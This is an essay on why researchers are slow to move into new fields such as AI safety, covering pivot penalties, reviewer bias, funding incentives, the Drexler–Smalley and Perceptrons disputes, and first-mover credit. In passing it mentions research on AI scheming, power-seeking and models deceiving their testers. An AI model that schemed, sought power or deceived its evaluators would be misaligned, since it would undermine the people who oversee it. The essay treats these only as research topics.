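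Hill and colleagues also found that inventors are less likely to cite high-pivot papers in their patents, and that the stock market puts a lower value on companies' high-pivot patents. But neither these measures nor citations in papers would show that a paper had persuaded a company to drop a dangerous design. High-pivot papers also tend to combine sources that other papers rarely combine, so newcomers may benefit a field even when they do badly from the move themselves.

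This objection matters a lot for deciding whether society needs more pivots. It matters less for understanding incentives, because universities reward citations whether or not they reflect the value of the work.

### Researchers pushed out of a subject

When a journal retracts a paper, usually because of error or misconduct, research that built on it suddenly loses value, which creates a natural experiment. Hill and colleagues followed 164,988 scientists who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction but had not co-written it. The comparison group was 162,793 scientists with similar output who had cited other papers from the same journals and years.

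After a retraction, the affected scientists moved 0.025 further from their earlier work on the pivot scale than the comparison group did, and the share of their papers that became hits fell by 0.4 percentage points. The 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper at least twice moved 0.037 further, and their share of hits fell by 0.7 points.

If retractions hurt these scientists only by making them change direction, a forced pivot sets them back three to five times as much as a voluntary one of the same size. Part of that difference is plausible, since people who choose to move can wait for a good opportunity. But a retraction may also make readers lose interest in related work, including that of people who stay, in which case some of the loss isn't caused by moving.

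A smaller test suggests that devaluation can hurt researchers even when they barely change direction. A 2015 project tried to reproduce 100 psychology papers from 2008 and failed with 64 of them. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of the failures moved by only 0.014 on the 0-to-1 pivot scale, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the move alone had caused that fall, a pivot across the whole scale would, at the same rate, lower the chance of a hit by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The retraction results are therefore good evidence that devaluation hurts researchers, but weaker evidence on how much of the damage comes from changing direction.

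They also show that scientists can stay with a research agenda after it loses value. Many of these scientists had cited the retracted paper only once, perhaps in passing, but even those who had cited it repeatedly went on doing nearly the same research as before.

### Researchers pulled into a subject

COVID-19 drew scientists to a subject that did not exist before the end of 2019. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. They identified 6,406 scientists who had started publishing in 2005 and wrote about COVID in 2020, and matched each with someone in the same field who had similar output but did not write about COVID. The scientists who wrote about COVID made much larger pivots from their earlier work than their matches did.

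Papers from 2020 were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by its journal, using the share of the journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits. At any given pivot size, COVID papers appeared in better journals than other papers. This is a field premium, the extra impact that work gets because its subject is in demand, whoever wrote it. Among COVID papers, those by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work still appeared in worse journals. The camel virologist could get the premium with little penalty for changing direction, while the crime modeller's larger pivot carried a penalty that offset much of it.

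The penalty remained after Hill and colleagues controlled for team size, new collaborators, funding, career age and earlier impact. However, journal placement got worse with distance in only 59.5% of fields for COVID papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers from the same year. Some of those fields had only a few dozen COVID papers, so part of the difference is noise. Distance may also matter less in a subject where almost everybody is new, which would be good news for the first people to enter a safety field.

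In 82% of fields, the scientists who moved into COVID research had longer careers on average than their colleagues, and in 83% their earlier work had more impact. In AI safety, students and outsiders moved before most professors. COVID research offered obvious rewards and threatened almost nobody's existing agenda, and lockdowns had made a lot of other research hard to continue. Established scientists moved quickly under those conditions, which gives the reward argument some support. Alignment research in 2015 offered few rewards and, if the devaluation argument is right, also threatened some agendas.

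COVID authors also worked in larger teams, with about 1.5 more members (28%) than was normal for their fields, and had unusually many new co-authors. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, but neither removed the penalty.

### How large a field premium must be

Let *h*₀ be the chance that a paper on the old subject becomes a hit, *h*₁ the chance after a move into a field with no premium, and *m* the premium, the factor by which the new field multiplies *h*₁. The premium exactly offsets the penalty for moving when *m* × *h*₁ = *h*₀, or *m* = *h*₀/*h*₁.

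| Move | Chance of a hit if staying | Chance after moving, without a premium | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest pivots, all authors | 7.4% | 2.2% | 3.4 |
| Smallest to largest pivots, same author | 7.1% | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| Change of broad field, pivot from 0.5 to 0.7 | 5.6% | 4.3% | 1.3 |
| Near move, pivot from 0.5 to 0.6 | 5.6% | 4.9% | 1.1 |

The lower two rows use a straight line that Hill and colleagues fitted to papers from 2010, in which the chance of a hit is 9.06% minus 6.87 percentage points times the pivot size. Both rows start from a pivot of 0.5, roughly the average for a paper in a field where the author already works. Most people who stay in their field are therefore not writing papers with tiny pivots, so the upper two rows overstate what they would give up. Hill and colleagues also roughly estimate, from more recent papers, that a change of broad field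 comes with a 40% lower chance of a hit, which would require a premium of about 1.7.

The near move represents a robustness researcher who starts writing about safety. The pivot of 0.6 is an assumption, but such a person would still read and cite papers from many of the same conferences. A premium of 1.1 is not much to expect for a subject that students and funders want, but 3.4 is. If the 3.4 premium also applied to insiders, about a quarter of their smallest-pivot papers would be among the 5% most cited.

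Hill and colleagues define a hit by comparing each paper with others in its field, so safety papers can have an above-average hit rate only if databases file them under AI in general. If safety had its own category, about 5% of its papers would be hits however popular the subject became.

The calculation assumes that a researcher cares only about hits, which leaves out salary and conscience, though either could decide whether they move. It also assumes that they write as many papers after the move as before, and that newcomers get the same premium as insiders. If papers by a researcher who moves far from their old subject are 35% less likely to be published, and unpublished papers never become hits, the same-author premium rises from 2.2 to 3.4. A year spent learning the new subject without publishing would raise it further.

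A longer time horizon can lower the premium a new field must offer to make up for a move. Hill and colleagues measure pivots against the previous three years, so a mover who keeps to the new subject soon stops counting as a newcomer. Suppose that the far mover's chance of a hit, before any premium, is 3.2% for three years and 7.1% after that. The field must then multiply the mover's chances by 2.2 if the move is judged over three years, by about 1.5 over five, and by about 1.2 over ten. This assumes a full recovery after three years, which is optimistic because nobody has shown that it happens. Still, the calculation suggests that a far move is hardest to justify for someone who faces a tenure decision in three years, and much easier for someone with a secure post and a decade of work ahead.

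The premium needed to justify a move also depends on the value of the old subject. If a new language model halves the chance that a paper on the old subject becomes a hit, from 7.1% to about 3.6%, even the far move needs a premium of only 1.1. Many NLP researchers were in a similar position after ChatGPT was released.

### Students who change subject before they have a career

An established researcher who changes direction gives up some of the benefit of their reputation and network. Applicants to doctoral programmes have little of either, so studying them helps test whether the penalty applies only to people with established careers. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 applications to one large American public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last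 degree.

Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between subjects by comparing the vocabulary of published abstracts. They compared applicants to the same programme in the same year, allowing for grades, test scores, undergraduate university, research experience and demographic background. The average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points from a base of 15.0%, a relative fall of 5.3%. This is about the same as the effect of a 0.06-point lower undergraduate grade average on the American four-point scale.

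A referee from the target field appears to help a great deal. The average penalty for a pivot was 1.07 points among applicants without one and 0.27 among those with one, or about three quarters smaller. The difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, though it was on both alternatives. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a letter from such a referee reassures the committee that the applicant is committed to the new subject. Students who get one may also be better prepared in ways that the data do not record.

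Among students who were admitted and enrolled, the average pivoter was also 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than someone who had stayed in the same subject. Xiang and colleagues found no clear difference in publications or citations, either on average or among the most successful students. These results come from a single university and cover only students the admissions committees had selected, presumably including the most promising pivoters.

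The penalty is much smaller than the one established researchers face, and many people entering AI safety would avoid it. On this measure, a computer science graduate who applies to a computer science department to study alignment has not changed subject, though a philosopher or physicist applying to the same department has. A summer project with somebody in machine learning who can write a reference may help the philosopher or physicist more than a slightly better grade.

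### What it costs to pay scientists to move

Funders can try to compensate scientists for changing direction. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money this would take, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. The NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists propose whatever they like, but it also sometimes sets aside money for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. Scientists who apply for that money often have to move away from their earlier work, so Myers could infer from who applied how much money they wanted in return for a given change in direction.

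He matched about 140,000 potential applicants with each of these competitions, giving about 20 million pairs, and scored how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to the competition's topic. He also accounted for the number of rivals each scientist could expect, since more money attracts more applicants. A one-standard-deviation rise in similarity increased the chance of applying by about four times as much as the same rise in money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

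A funder would have to offer about four times as much money to make a scientist accept a topic one standard deviation less similar to their past work. The abstract of an early draft of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year. Such a change is modest, and most outsiders would call the old and new projects the same kind of research. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and one standard deviation further away would be a monkey trial of a vaccine against an HIV-like virus.

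*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), written for a general audience, estimates that a scientist would change direction by 30% only if they expected roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. Myers also compared grant winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their work moved towards the topic the NIH had requested, but both effects faded after four to five years. If safety grants work the same way, some professors who take them will return to their old subjects when the money ends.

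The dollar figures do not apply to AI. In a biomedical laboratory, a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a change of topic can make it useless, whereas a machine-learning group can run safety experiments on the chips it already has. NIH applicants could also enter large open competitions that required no change of topic, so a targeted grant had to be more attractive than those. But Myers's estimate also includes scientists' tastes and the limits of their knowledge, which presumably exist in computer science too.

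In the published version of the study, Myers concluded that targeted grants may still more than make up for their added expense, because more productive scientists pursue them.

He was more surprised that the large funding agencies paid almost nothing for the change itself. He knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist redirect a laboratory, because funders nearly always expect new results. Hill and colleagues' data are consistent with this. The larger a paper's pivot, the less likely it was to acknowledge a grant, and COVID papers acknowledged one less often than other papers at every pivot size. A professor who wants to retrain will therefore usually have to do it unpaid or with money meant for something else.

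## How reviewers and leading scientists treat new fields

A researcher who moves to a new subject despite the drawbacks still needs papers, grants and a post in it. The established researchers who decide who gets these also train the students, and they can hold a new field back without meaning to if each finds familiar work even slightly more convincing. Suppose a young researcher needs a paper, a grant and a job, and choosing the new subject lowers the chance of each by 15%. The chance of getting all three falls by 39%, because 0.85³ is about 0.61. The next students then find fewer supervisors in the subject and fewer reviewers who understand their papers.

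This caution looks like the resistance that the devaluation argument predicts, but the motive is different. A reviewer protecting an agenda would be hardest on work that competes with it, while a cautious reviewer would be hard on anything unfamiliar. Most of the data that could distinguish the two motives comes from biomedicine, where records of grants and papers are unusually complete.

### When a leading scientist dies

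The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Earlier research gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) instead tested Planck's idea on ordinary research by looking at what happens to a subject when its leading figure dies early.

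"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61, and about two in five died suddenly.

Azoulay and colleagues identified each scientist's subfields from the papers he or she had published as last author in the five years before death. Life scientists usually list the head of the laboratory last. For each of these papers, an algorithm in PubMed, the US database of biomedical research, found related papers by their keywords, titles and abstracts, ignoring who had cited or worked with whom. Each paper and its related papers counted as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 last-author papers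 from that period and therefore 12 subfields. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in total, and the median subfield contained 58 papers when the scientist died.

For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues looked in the same journals and years for papers by elite scientists who were still alive. They matched these on the number of authors, the scientist's age and citations, which gave 31,142 control subfields. Their model estimates how the yearly number of papers in a subfield changed after a scientist's death, relative to the controls. It adjusts for the calendar year, the subfield's age and its usual level of activity, and leaves out the dead scientist's own papers. A coefficient *β* corresponds to a change of 100 × (*e*^*β* − 1) per cent.

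The number of papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% (*β* = −0.232), while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6% (*β* = 0.082). Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the total rose by about 5%, which could be chance. Both effects grew over time, and NIH grants followed the same pattern.

The extra papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that ended up among the most cited 1% of their year, but no more that ended up in the bottom quarter. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the dead scientist's rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew mostly on ideas from outside it, and they did not usually overturn its accepted views.

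The dead scientists had rarely been in a position to block anyone. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a dominant figure was enough to keep outsiders away. They then split the subfields at the median of several measures to see where entry was easiest:

| Feature of the subfield | Rise in non-collaborators' papers where it is low | Where it is high |
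|---|---|---|
| Scientist's citations | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| Scientist's NIH funding | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another* | 22.4% | 6.9% |
| Tendency of its researchers to work in closed groups* | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Editorials written by the scientist's co-authors, a sign that they edit journals* | 15.8% | 9.0% |
| Co-authors on NIH grant panels* | 14.3% | −7.5% |

*Only subfields whose scientist had above-median citations.

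Outsiders entered a subfield most after the deaths of the most eminent scientists. Where the dead scientist's co-authors sat on grant panels, outsiders did not come in at all, though this estimate rests on few subfields and has a wide margin of error. Several of the other differences could also be due to chance, and Azoulay and colleagues treat all these differences as correlations. Still, they fit the idea that a group of colleagues can keep outsiders away after its leader dies.

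The study is good evidence that leading scientists affect who enters a subject, but weak evidence about their motives. Outsiders may keep away because they expect the leader to solve the best problems first, which would be a sensible decision rather than a sign of unfair treatment. The harm to science is also unclear, because the newcomers did not publish more in total and so were at least partly moving effort from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods.

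An AI researcher could found a separate safety field without entering any leader's speciality. But anyone arguing within deep learning that its methods were dangerous had to contradict the three most famous people in the subject, who, as Krueger recalls, were all playing down the risk. Two of them, Bengio and Hinton, publicly changed their minds in 2023. On this account, this should have encouraged newcomers much as a leading scientist's death would, but the effect is hard to isolate because it came within months of ChatGPT's release.

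### How grant reviewers score novel and familiar work

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real competition. An American medical school invited ideas for research on hormone-related disease, offered $2,500 for each of the best 12, and received 150 proposals. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how other reviewers had scored them.

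A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked the proposals by novelty, which they measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 22 were new, its share would be a third.

In a model that controlled for topic and the author's record, the most novel proposal had an expected score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty raised scores.

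Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own. Those closest to a proposal's subject scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones did. This could mean they were protecting their own research from competition, so Boudreau and colleagues looked for other signs of self-interest. Reviewers with this motive should have been especially hard on proposals that were both close and novel, or on the very closest ones. Neither pattern appeared, and senior reviewers behaved like junior ones. The simpler explanation is that experts notice more faults, and that even experts misjudge ideas their experience hasn't prepared them for.

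Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse. Their reviewers also had little to gain by giving a rival a low score, since they were judging short proposals for seed money from one school. Reviewers may be more tempted to do so on a national panel that funds their own field.

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson looked for the same effect in 1,450 ordinary reviews of biomedical funding applications, where reviewers could see the applicants' names (*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, 2016). Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd* that the harshest critiques again often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

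NIH committees seem to work the other way. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) found that their members are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), describes the method in detail. It covers almost 100,000 applications and counts a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists are cited more, so simply comparing applicants the reviewers had cited with those they hadn't would confuse closeness with quality.

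To avoid this problem, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. In the 2013 version of the paper, each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality.

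The same closeness made decisions better informed. Li measured an application's quality by counting citations to papers based on its preliminary results, which scientists usually publish even when the NIH rejects the application. Committees' decisions followed quality over 50% more closely when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Excluding close reviewers would remove the favouritism but lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

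Some of this favouritism may be self-interest, because a grant to a similar project brings attention to the reviewer's own subject. Much of it could also be taste. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li imagines reviewing two researchers and says, "I'm just going to on average prefer the one who works in my area". Some favouritism is not about ideas. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, examined 37,073 applications to the European Research Council and found that reviewers gave higher scores to applicants who shared their country of work or citizenship, a preference that shared tastes or better information probably do not explain.

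Boudreau and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Li's because NIH reviewers know the applicants' names and discuss proposals together. Either way, a new field is at a disadvantage. A panel with no member from the field has nobody who can argue for the field's applications or easily tell the good ones from the bad. Its members may fund the projects they know even if they have nothing against the newcomer.

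### Slow recognition after publication

Novel work that gets through review can take years to attract readers. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) followed 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. It classed a paper as novel if its references included journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals from distant subjects. Only 11% of papers made a new combination, and the top 1% in each field counted as highly novel.

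Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable ordinary papers of being among the most cited 1%. They were less likely to be in that group during their first three years, and became more likely only from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to overtake ordinary ones. Much of the recognition came from other fields. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of average citations.

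This is consistent with the pivot penalty, because a researcher can combine distant sources without leaving a familiar subject. Like the penalty for changing subject, the delay matters most to people who face a tenure decision soon.

NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) describes the finding as a sign that peer evaluators are often too cautious. The data fit that explanation, but they include only published papers. If researchers expected leading journals to reject their unusual papers and sent them elsewhere, the journal gap would look the same. The delay may occur because readers need time to work out how an unusual paper is useful.

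### Drexler, Smalley and nanotechnology

A dispute between named people can show more about motives. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He described molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place, and warned that self-copying versions might run out of control. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* worked out the physics, but only in theory.

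In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with a first-year budget of nearly $500 million. Many chemists and materials scientists could apply for the money by relabelling work they were already doing. A few months later Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that self-replicating machines could threaten humanity and that researchers should give up work on them. The word "nanotechnology" now referred both to the newly funded research and to the machines in this old warning.

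Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers could not work. He wrote that a machine would have to hold all the atoms around a reaction to control it, but the "fingers" needed to hold them would not fit in the space, and the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already position molecules without them.

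The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make most of the materials Drexler had in mind. Drexler said his machines would do a different, dry kind of chemistry. Smalley finished by accusing Drexler and his followers of frightening children. The same week, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The House version had provided for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's subject, but the final law replaced it with a study of molecular self-assembly, which chemists already worked on.

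J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who sided with Drexler, describes the episode in *Where Is My Flying Car?* as an example of what he calls the Machiavelli effect. Machiavelli wrote in *The Prince* that an innovator makes enemies of everyone who does well under the old order and gets only lukewarm support from those who might do well under the new one. Hall thinks central funding makes this worse, because a group that controls the money can keep it from outsiders.

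Smalley and his colleagues had something to lose. Fear of runaway machines could have turned Congress against all nanotechnology research, and if Drexler's version was the real nanotechnology, their own work might look like ordinary chemistry. Smalley had testified in favour of the initiative and founded a company to make carbon nanotubes. But he had not always been hostile to Drexler's ideas, since he credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology.

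His objections were partly sound. The argument about fingers mostly did not apply to what Drexler had proposed, and in 1999 experimenters had used the tip of a microscope to bond a single molecule to a single atom. But nobody had built anything that could carry out long sequences of such steps reliably. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that it could not reliably predict what such systems might achieve, and favoured funding researchers who could test the ideas by experiment. A careful reviewer with no stake in the dispute could have turned Drexler down because nobody had shown that assemblers would work, but could not have justified calling them impossible.

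This case supports the devaluation argument better than the grant studies do, since the critics had a clear interest in getting rid of a safety concern. But they were defending new money, which was part of the reason they had come to the subject. The reward argument implies that a promising label will attract established scientists, but it doesn't cover whether they will tolerate the people who made the label attractive.

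### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Deep learning once lost a dispute like this. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The US Navy paid for the work, and newspapers predicted machines that would walk and talk. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT preferred programs that followed explicit rules for handling symbols. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that networks with one layer of adjustable connections could not do certain tasks.

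The best-known example is to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 0 or 1, and let the network answer "yes" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. It then has to satisfy four conditions:

- Neither input is on, so the answer is no: 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first is on, so the answer is yes: *w*₁ > *t*
- Only the second is on, so the answer is yes: *w*₂ > *t*
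- Both are on, so the answer is no: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

The two "yes" conditions together give *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights can work. A second layer solves the problem, but researchers did not yet have a good general way to train one. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment" was that extending the work to more layers would be sterile.

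The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of those involved for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) and found that the familiar story, in which Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) killed neural network research, was too simple. Rosenblatt and others already knew about the limits of single-layer networks, and some groups had moved to other work before 1969 because they could not train networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert had not proved that larger networks would fail, but supporters of symbolic AI treated the question as settled. Olazaran argues that the story of a decisive proof helped establish their approach as the proper way to do AI.

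Minsky and Papert had a professional interest in the outcome, because the US defence research agency was paying for symbolic AI at MIT and neural networks competed with it for money and students. In a 1988 essay, Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the book, and that he and Minsky had acted partly because they saw funding and effort going to waste. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, but someone can want to stop what they see as waste without wanting the money for themselves. Minsky also knew neural networks well, having written his doctoral thesis on them.

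*Perceptrons* correctly proved limits on single-layer networks, but its guess that adding layers would not help was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Rosenblatt had died 15 years earlier. It is hard to judge how much the delay held the field back, because the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for the networks that later succeeded. A more generous funding panel might have kept the research community together without getting many results from it.

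### Why AI safety papers were missing from conferences

AI safety in the early 2010s had some of the same weaknesses as Drexler's nanotechnology: long arguments, few experiments, and a public warning that could embarrass the people who would have to review its papers. But many safety researchers did not submit papers to conferences, so the field's absence there can't be attributed to reviewers alone.

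Safety researchers outside universities published on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed the reasons they tended to give him for avoiding machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, they said that they were already working with the people they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

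None of these is a complaint about unfair reviewers. That is some evidence against the idea that gatekeepers kept safety research out, but people who expect a rejection may decide that they are too busy. Li told Kellogg Insight that researchers who expect bias may likewise put less into their research and grant applications. The outsiders that Azoulay and colleagues studied also stayed away without anyone rejecting them.

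Some researchers thought they had no time for academic publishing. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might feel they cannot "be standing around writing". Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. This time pressure would exist even if reviewers did not resist new fields.

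However, academics were often unfriendly. Saphra compared their reaction to being suspicious of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger wrote that some claims on LessWrong made established researchers think its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", the point at which people know little but are very confident. Professors could react this way even if they saw no threat to their own research agendas, because the forum mixed technical work with posts on transhumanism, and its users had endorsed, without much evidence, claims about how advanced AI would behave.

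Staying away from academic venues probably made the problem worse. Machine-learning conferences recruit many of their reviewers from people who have published there, so a community that rarely submits papers has few members among the reviewers when it does. It also misses outside criticism. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability did not engage with academic venues and kept reinventing existing methods. Critics quoted in the publication Transformer warn that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, comes mostly from a small, tight-knit group that may read too much into its results.

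The forums also have gatekeepers. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong; a job in alignment is not enough. If Li's findings apply here, those members are likely to be good at telling strong alignment work from weak but to overrate alignment work in general.

Reviewers accepted safety research that looked like machine learning research. In 2017 the main machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, published work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on training systems from human preferences, which later became a standard way to train chatbots. In 2021 it published a mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues on why many goals would lead an AI system to seek power. Power-seeking AI is close to the field's most extreme worry, so the topic alone did not rule a paper out. Both of these papers were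 accepted, though, and rejected ones are much harder to find.

More recently, ICLR, another leading conference, has listed alignment and safety among the subject areas that authors can choose, in a category with fairness and privacy. This shows that the organisers expect such papers, but not how reviewers treat them. A rising number of safety papers would not show how reviewers treat them either, because the number rises whenever more people submit. A better test would compare acceptance rates for safety papers and other papers with similar methods and similarly experienced authors. Even then the results would be noisy, because many overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. The practice is so common that ICML, a third big conference, has published a statement condemning it.

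The clearest reports of self-interested gatekeeping over safety research come from companies. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not quality, and that the process affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. If these accounts from former staff are accurate, a safety researcher who leaves a university for a company to get access to its models may exchange sceptical reviewers for ones with a direct financial stake in the result.

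## How academic credit rewards a new concern

Scientists give most of the credit for a result to whoever publishes it first. In an old field, researchers have already published most of the obvious results. In a young safety field, a researcher who gets past the gatekeepers can still be the first to define a problem, build a test for it or show that a standard method fails on it. Later papers on the problem then have to cite that researcher's work. In 2016, for example, Dario Amodei and five colleagues described five practical problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and thousands of papers have cited it since.

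### The value of being early

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, calculated how large this advantage should be if researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite. In the model, each new paper cites *m* earlier ones on average. Its chance of citing a particular paper is proportional to *k* + *r*, where *k* is the number of citations that paper already has and *r* is a constant that gives uncited papers a chance. Let *t* be a paper's place in the order of publication, from 0 for the first to 1 for the latest. Its expected number of citations is then

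*γ*(*t*) = *r* × (*t*^(−1/(*α* − 1)) − 1), where *α* = 2 + *r*/*m*

Newman fitted the model to 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, a subject that began to grow rapidly in the late 1990s, and got *r* = 6.38 and *α* = 2.28. With those values, the model predicts about 60 citations for a paper that appeared 5% of the way through the set and about 5 for one at the midpoint. Actual citation counts followed the same curve. The first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations each, and the next 10%, published only a little later, averaged 26.

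The quality of a paper plays no part in this model. Newman draws the cynical conclusion that a scientist who wants fame should write a modest paper in next year's hottest field rather than an outstanding one in this year's. Early papers might also be better, but *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compares pairs of physics papers on similar subjects, and again the earlier paper tended to get more citations.

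But the network data overstate what a pioneer can expect. Newman collected five early, well-cited papers and everything that cited them, which builds in some of the early advantage and leaves out every subject that never took off. Someone who was first in a subject that nobody else entered got almost no credit for it, and in 2010 nobody could be sure that others would enter alignment.

The advantage also depends on the field being new. Newman found that papers on adult neural stem cells had no first-mover effect because they belonged to a larger, established literature that authors could cite instead. Parts of AI safety also belong to an established literature. A paper on making image classifiers robust competes for citations with many years of earlier work, whereas the first demonstration that a language model deceives its testers has little earlier work to compete with.

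### Whether the gamble pays

A researcher who tries to be first may end up with nothing to publish. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans estimated whether the extra credit for being first makes up for this risk. Using 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry, they linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same article. A "repeat" project studies only known links, a "new" project connects known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" introduces a chemical that nobody had studied.

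| Project | Average citations if published | Success rate needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | Same |
| New | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat project's rate |
| Jump | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat project's rate |

The last column is the repeat project's average divided by the riskier project's. If a repeat project succeeds nine times in ten, a jump has to succeed about six times in ten to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often, and conclude that the extra citations do not make up for the risk. But their data contain only published articles, so they are judging the failure rate rather than measuring it. Hill and colleagues found that the largest pivots had a 35% lower publication rate. If the same were true of jumps, they would almost exactly break even. That comparison is loose, since a pivot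 is not the same as a new chemical and Hill's figure leaves out projects that failed before becoming preprints.

Scientists behave as though the safe choice is better. About 86% of the links in the articles repeated known ones, and the preference for them grew even as the number of unexplored links increased. Winners of 137 scientific prizes took risks more often than their colleagues, and Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take risks at all because they hope for such recognition. But a list of prizewinners leaves out everyone who took the same risks and failed.

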